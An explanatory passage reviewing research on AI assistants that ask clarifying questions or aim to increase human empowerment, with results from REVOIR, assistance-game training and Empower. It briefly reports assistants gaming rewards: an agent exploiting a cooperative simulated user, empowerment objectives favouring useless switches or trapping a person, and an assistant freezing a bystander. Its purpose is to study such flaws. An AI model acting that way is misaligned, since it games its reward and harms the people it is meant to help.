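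Suppose someone asks for an advertisement in Portuguese. The assistant assigns a 70% chance to their wanting Brazilian Portuguese and 30% to European. The right version is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking first reduces the value by 0.1. If the assistant doesn't ask, it should write the Brazilian version, which is worth 0.7 on average. If it asks, it will get the version right, for a value of $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$, so it should ask.

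Suppose instead that the text is a set of internal notes, and that a reader who wanted the European version would still get a value of 0.8 from the Brazilian one. Translating without asking is then worth $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.94$, so the assistant should do that, even though it is as uncertain as before. An assistant that always asked until it was 90% sure would ask in both cases.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, because it values each question as though it would act straight after the reply. It can still ask again, but it may overlook a question whose only use is to prepare for a better one. (Planning further ahead helped in the harder version of Zhu and colleagues' corridor task.)

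### Cooking for someone with hidden preferences

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a trained assistant on ADAPT, a set of simulated cooking tasks. The user has preferences such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first, and the score is the share of these that the finished meal satisfies. All the methods used Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model. These are the results for users whose preferences the methods hadn't seen:

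| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Told the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

*ReAct* is a common way of prompting a model to reason before each action. The examples in the table are other users' preference profiles included in REVOIR's prompt. REVOIR reached 58.8% with users whose own profiles were among the examples, compared with 44.1% for the fine-tuned assistant. The 56.0% it reached with new users is the fairer figure. In both cases, REVOIR asked roughly a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned assistant.

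How REVOIR represented the goal mattered as much as its rule for asking. The version in the table keeps a separate probability for each preference, much as AssistanceZero makes a separate prediction for each cell, so neither has to guess a whole goal at once. Without examples, a version of REVOIR that kept whole preference profiles satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, no better than ReAct. Even the assistant that knew every preference satisfied only about two-thirds of them, so a large part of the remaining shortfall comes from carrying out the plan.

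### When a correction makes asking pointless

In the advertisement example, acting was final. Suppose instead that the user can reply, "European, please," at a cost of 0.1, and get the right version. If the assistant translates straight away, the result is worth

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.97,$$

compared with 0.9 if it asks first. A question costs the user 0.1 every time, but a correction costs 0.1 only when the guess was wrong. Asking becomes the better choice only if a correction costs more than a third of the advertisement's value, perhaps because someone has already printed it.

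Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this with ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several remakes. A language model played the user, and another scored the final answer from 0 to 1. In one version, the first answer ended the conversation, and in the other, the user could correct it. These are the results with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Questions, no corrections | Score | Questions, with corrections | Corrections | Score |
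|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, low word limit | 1.9 | 0.54 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR, high word limit | 5.6 | 0.55 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.56 |
| Reducing uncertainty, low word limit | 2.0 | 0.53 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.54 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.57 |

REVOIR penalizes reading and writing only beyond the word limit. When users could correct it, REVOIR asked about half as many questions, while the other methods asked more. With the low limit, though, the corrections slightly outnumbered the questions avoided. The scores also span a narrow range, from 0.49 for answering immediately to 0.62 for a model that was shown the correct answer and restated it in its own words. REVOIR's main advantage here is therefore saving the user effort.

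To save computation, REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the weight of the most likely intent, whatever the answer contains. This can overvalue acting. For the internal notes, a reader who is content with the Brazilian version wouldn't send a correction, but REVOIR would still count $0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27$ for a possible correction. Added to the 0.94 from acting, this gives 1.21, although no translation is worth more than 1.

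These tests also used Llama 3.1 70B, Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025), and GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (both 2026). With GPT-5.4-mini, the researchers also varied how much a ReAct agent reasoned before it replied. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers didn't improve consistently. The other reasoning models showed similar trends. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to improve their answers rather than to consider whether the request was clear. The reasoning models tested were all small and low-cost, so the finding may not hold for the strongest models.

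Asking fewer questions can be reasonable. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reasoned more, it answered the question about Santa with a list of actors from four versions of the story. Its direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions. Listing several answers is another form of hedging, like bringing the plates before knowing which table they are for. The scoring favoured this approach because it didn't penalise length, but a short list may well be less trouble for a user than a question.

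These experiments used only simulated users. When nine people from the researchers' university reviewed some of the conversations, they agreed with the simulated user on 72 of 89 decisions to accept or reject an answer. But they agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections, so real people might correct the assistant less often than the simulated user did.

### Training a chatbot in an assistance game

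REVOIR plans during the conversation and leaves the language model unchanged. Laidlaw and colleagues propose using an assistance game to train the model, in place of RLHF. The state is the conversation so far, and the user and assistant take turns until the user ends it. The other parts are:

- **Goals:** a large collection of written descriptions of tasks that people might want done.
- **Human model:** a language model that plays a user with one of these tasks, possibly after fine-tuning on real chats.
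- **Reward:** a judgement by another language model, which sees the task description and decides whether the assistant completed the task.

For a coding assistant, a set of tests could replace the description and the judge. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the assistant to learn to ask questions, especially when a task is too complex to describe in one or two messages. They also expect it to have less reason to deceive the user.

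Two papers from early 2025 address parts of this problem. *CollabLLM* (2025) rewards a reply according to how simulated conversations continue after it, so a question can be rewarded if it leads to a better answer. *SWEET-RL* (2025) trains models to collaborate over several turns and scores each programming task with ten tests. Its algorithm performed more than 6% better than other multi-turn methods.

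Suh and colleagues later tried almost the whole method. In their comparison of simulated users, they took the task descriptions from real conversations and showed them to the judges. People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulated user, and its lead tended to grow in later turns. On a standard set of requests, its answers became clearer and more specific, but its code and calculations didn't become significantly more accurate.

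Their judges rated the quality of the responses, so an assistant could score well without completing the task. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) use a more exact reward. They start with a detailed description of an image, remove some details, and have a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant questions a simulated user who knows the full description, then writes its own description for an image generator. Its reward is the share of the missing details that it recovered. For example, if the request left out the car's red color, the cat on the left and the cloudy sky, an assistant that recovers the first two gets a reward of two-thirds.

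Some of the simulated users run out of patience, so the assistant learns to ask about important details first. In a test with 76 people over 456 sessions, Qwen3-8B trained this way helped people match a reference image significantly better than the untrained model did, with fewer questions and in less time. This is good evidence that questioning skills learned from simulated users can carry over to real ones, at least when people have a definite image to aim for.

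This works only if the simulated user doesn't reveal its goal too easily. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an assistant that earned reward for reducing its uncertainty about the user's goal. It learned to ask whether the user had anything else to add, and the cooperative simulated user responded by revealing the next part of the goal. This strategy earned high rewards in training but didn't carry over to tasks that needed precise questions. Training with a less forthcoming user fixed the problem. Pranav M R and colleagues likewise told their simulated user never to volunteer details.

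These experiments haven't tested the claim about deception, because they measure preferences, completed checklists, passed tests and recovered details rather than whether an assistant is more honest than one trained with RLHF. A direct test would give the simulated user only some of a program's tests, reward the assistant for passing all of them, and check whether it reported faults that the user couldn't see. How to get a capable enough judge is also an open question. Laidlaw and colleagues want a judge as capable as the assistant, and Suh and colleagues used judges about ten times the size of the model they trained, but developers of the most capable models have no larger model to use.

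The training methods also differ from AssistanceZero's. Suh and colleagues and Pranav M R and colleagues use reinforcement learning that, like PPO, makes a reply more likely if the conversation went well, without planning ahead. PPO failed in Minecraft, but a language model doesn't begin by acting at random, because it already encodes a lot about what people ask for. REVOIR is closer to AssistanceZero's search because it predicts the user's intent and reply before choosing what to do. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues don't train a model to imitate those choices, the step that let AssistanceZero play just as well with its search turned off.

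## Helping without inferring the goal

The assistants described so far try to infer what someone wants. Another group of researchers considers this too fragile when there are many possible goals, because an assistant that settles on the wrong one can work against the person. They propose that the assistant instead increase what the person can bring about and let the person choose the goal.

### Measuring what someone can bring about

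*Empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much information a person's actions carry about future states:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s) = \max_{p(a)} \big[ H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s) \big]$$

$A$ is the person's action, or a sequence of actions, and $S'$ is the resulting state. $H$ is entropy, so the mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The maximum is over every way the person might choose their actions, so empowerment measures what they could do. If outcomes don't depend on chance, empowerment equals $\log_2$ of the number of different outcomes they can produce.

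Suppose someone is in a corridor with a locked door on the left and an open one on the right. They can try the left door, go through the right one, or stay put. Trying the locked door has the same result as staying, so there are two possible outcomes and the person's empowerment is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. If an assistant unlocks the left door, there are three possible outcomes and the person's empowerment rises to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. The assistant can tell that unlocking the door adds 0.58 bits without knowing which room the person wants. If both doors led to the same room, unlocking the left one would add nothing.

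### AvE

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) add the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to any other reward the assistant has. They first tested this on a grid where a simulated person is trapped by blocks that only the assistant can move. They estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 trajectories and counting the distinct final states.

They also tested assistants that inferred the person's goal. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal, and the average number of steps in the successful ones:

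| Assistant | Trapped in corner | Steps | Trapped in centre | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the goal | 100% | 4.10 | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers goal, two candidates, one correct | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers goal, two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers goal, every cell a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.80 |

Inference was better when the list of possible goals was short and correct. Otherwise, empowerment was more reliable but slower. Inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal, because the person then waited beside the block and the assistant learned nothing more. Du and colleagues point out that switching to empowerment at that moment would free the person, and they suggest combining the two methods.

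The assistant's model of the human is partly at fault, though. Someone who stops next to a block probably wants what is underneath it, and an assistant whose model allowed for blocked goals could infer this if the true goal was on its list of candidates.

In a second test, 20 people landed a simulated spacecraft with the help of a copilot that could override their controls but couldn't see the landing site. Calculating empowerment was too slow for training with real people, so the researchers used a rough substitute, the variance of the craft's final positions in ten random simulations. Adding this to the copilot's reward raised successful landings from 17% to 33% ($p < 0.0001$), mainly because the copilot kept the craft slow and stable. The copilot still needed its ordinary reward for landing in the right place. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot hovered and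 prevented the player from landing.

### Learning the measure from experience

Random simulations become a poor guide as the environment gets more complicated. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train neural networks to estimate a related quantity, *effective empowerment*:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, I(a_t^H; s^+ \mid s_t)\Big]$$

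Here $s^+$ is a state drawn at random from later in the episode, with nearer states more likely. Effective empowerment does not involve a maximum, so it measures the influence of the person's actual behaviour. If the person in the corridor chooses each action a third of the time, their effective empowerment over the next state is 0.92 bits with the left door locked and 1.58 bits with it unlocked.

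The estimator uses *contrastive learning*, in which a network learns to tell real pairs from mismatched ones:

1. It learns to give a high score when a later state really followed from the current state and both players' actions, and a low score when the later state comes from some other moment. Apart from a constant, this score approaches $\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{P(s^+)}$.
2. It learns another score without the human's action, which approaches $\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R)}{P(s^+)}$.
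3. Subtracting the second score from the first gives $\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R)}$, which is how much more likely the human's action made the later state. The assistant receives this as its reward and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning.

If both doors are unlocked, someone who goes left ends up in the left room with probability 1, compared with 1/3 if their action is unknown, so the reward is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. If the left door is locked, trying it or staying put gives a reward of only $\log_2 1.5 \approx 0.58$ bits, while going right still gives 1.58 bits. The average is 0.92 bits, as before.

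Myers and colleagues also prove a link to the person's reward. If $J$ is that reward averaged over possible goals and $\mathcal{E}$ is effective empowerment, then

$$J \ge \frac{e}{\beta} \sqrt{\mathcal{E}}.$$

The proof assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational with rationality $\beta$, that they can eventually reach every state, and that $\gamma$ is close to 1. It also assumes that the possible rewards are spread uniformly over states, so no outcome is more likely to matter than any other. Even then, the result is only a lower bound, so raising empowerment raises the reward the person is guaranteed but not necessarily the reward they get.

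In tests on Du and colleagues' grid with between 2 and 10 blocks, the new method did about as well as AvE in the easiest version, though it took longer to learn. In the harder ones it did much better than AvE, goal inference and reward inference. Myers and colleagues then tried Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a behaviour-cloned model as the human player:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random actions |
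|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In these tests, which involved no real people, the assistant that inferred rewards did no better than random actions in two kitchens and much worse in the third. Empowerment clearly worked better than this inference method, but a better inference method might have done as well.

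The assistant's behaviour in Coordination Ring shows both the appeal of the approach and a problem with it. The assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot. This followed the human's lead but meant ignoring a second pot that was nearly full.

### Stopping where code becomes hard to predict

Coding assistants often suggest a long block that begins well and then does something the programmer didn't intend. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, train an assistant to write the predictable part and then stop. Their method, *Empower*, builds its training data from finished text, without any ratings:

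1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Use a language model that hasn't seen the programming problem to calculate the probability of each *token* (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold, $2^{-\eta}$.
4. Train the assistant to produce that continuation and then stop.

With $\eta = 0.32$, the threshold is about 80%. If the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the combined probability is 83% after four tokens and 33% after five. The assistant therefore learns to write four tokens and leave the fifth to the programmer.

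A token can't carry more information about the rest of the program than its own entropy, so a programmer loses little empowerment by letting the assistant write a predictable token. But an unpredictable token may be unimportant, such as the name of a variable, so the assistant hands back control for trivial choices as well as important ones.

The method still involves some guessing about what the programmer wants, because code is predictable when most of the programs someone might be writing continue in the same way. In effect, the assistant does the work that the likely goals have in common, as the helper did when it started on the back wall before it knew whether the building was a hut or a hall.

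Ellis and colleagues used 4,138 competitive-programming problems. The solutions came from a language model, not from people, and the researchers didn't remove the incorrect ones. They then tested assistants on 554 other problems with a larger language model as the programmer. In each round, this simulated programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion and wrote up to ten tokens of its own. The SFT baseline in the table learned from the same kind of programs but always continued for 20 tokens:

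| Assistant | Simulated programmer | Solved with Empower | With SFT | With untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 8.6% |

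Ellis and colleagues report that Empower raised the success rate by an average of 192% over an SFT baseline. Only the second row of results fits that figure, and the average gain across the six rows is about 107%. That still roughly doubles the success rate, and it is good evidence for the stopping rule because the SFT assistant differs mainly in where it stops. But SFT was a weak baseline, since the untrained assistant beat it in four rows. The results also omit the simulated programmer working alone, so they don't show whether these small assistants helped the programmer, a much larger model, or only hindered it less.

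### The study with 18 programmers

Eighteen people each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Empower, with $\eta = 4$, which allows longer suggestions than the setting used in the simulations. The other was the same model without this training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

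| | Empower | Untrained, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 people preferred Empower ($p = 0.015$). This $p$-value matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. Empower made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 31% higher rate ($p = 0.0002$). Most people (61%) also rated its suggestions as more relevant, but this result was not statistically significant ($p = 0.24$).

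People accepted a larger share of Empower's suggestions but probably used less of its code. Multiplying the averages gives about 17 accepted suggestions per person with Empower and 21 with the other assistant, and Empower's suggestions were about half as long. Its clearer advantage is that people had to deal with about 191 unwanted suggestions instead of 312. Ellis and colleagues don't report whether people solved more problems or finished sooner. They also compared Empower with an untrained assistant, so we don't know whether people would prefer it to one trained to be brief in some other way.

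A person's preference for an assistant does not prove that it gives them more control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them.

### Options that don't matter

Empowerment counts the outcomes a person can bring about, whether or not anyone wants them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with four possible goals and three time steps. The assistant can either activate a panel of seven useless switches or make all four goals reachable. With the panel, the person can flip one switch or do nothing at each step, which allows $8^3 = 512$ histories, or 9 bits. With the goals, they can reach one of four at one of three steps, or none, which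 allows 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore activates the switches and leaves every goal out of reach.

Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose counting goals instead in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. For each goal in a broad set, they calculate the discounted probability that the person would reach it if they tried, then combine these probabilities into a single measure of power. The switches would add nothing to this measure unless the set included separate goals for their positions. The assistant still never tries to learn which goal is the real one, but it now needs a set of possible goals and a model of how people pursue each of them, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary. The measure also treats all the goals in the set alike, so whoever chooses the set decides which options matter.

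An assistant that values open options may also have a reason to stop people from finishing. Suppose each door in the corridor locks for good behind anyone who uses it, and the rooms offer no further choices. The person picks each of the three actions equally often until they leave, and the assistant adds up their effective empowerment over the next state, with a discount factor of 0.95. If it unlocks the left door, the person stays in the corridor for another step only a third of the time, so the total is

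$$\frac{1.585}{1 - 0.95 \times \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 2.32.$$

If it leaves the door locked, each step is worth less, but the person stays two-thirds of the time:

$$\frac{0.918}{1 - 0.95 \times \tfrac{2}{3}} \approx 2.50.$$

The assistant does better by leaving the door locked and keeping the person in the corridor. Myers and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this case, because someone who has entered a room can no longer reach every state. They acknowledge the general problem with the example of a couple who decide to have a child. The couple will have fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them for that reason.

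### Direct comparisons with goal inference

The grid and Overcooked tests compared the two approaches by how well they helped the person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, compared their effects on a bystander. They trained assistants in small grids with a user, a bystander and movable boxes, some to maximise the user's effective empowerment and others to infer and pursue the user's goal. They then counted the layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random:

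| What the assistant can do | Empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander to prevent interference with the user's goal. The other assistant had less reason to do so, because its estimate of the user's empowerment assumed that the bystander would move at random. Neither objective included the bystander's interests, so an assistance game whose reward did include them might produce a different result.

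All the direct comparisons used simulated people. The closest test with real people is the spacecraft study, where the copilot without the empowerment term could still learn to guess the landing site from the player's last 20 inputs. Ellis and colleagues' study had no assistant designed to infer goals, and the Minecraft trial had none that maximised empowerment.
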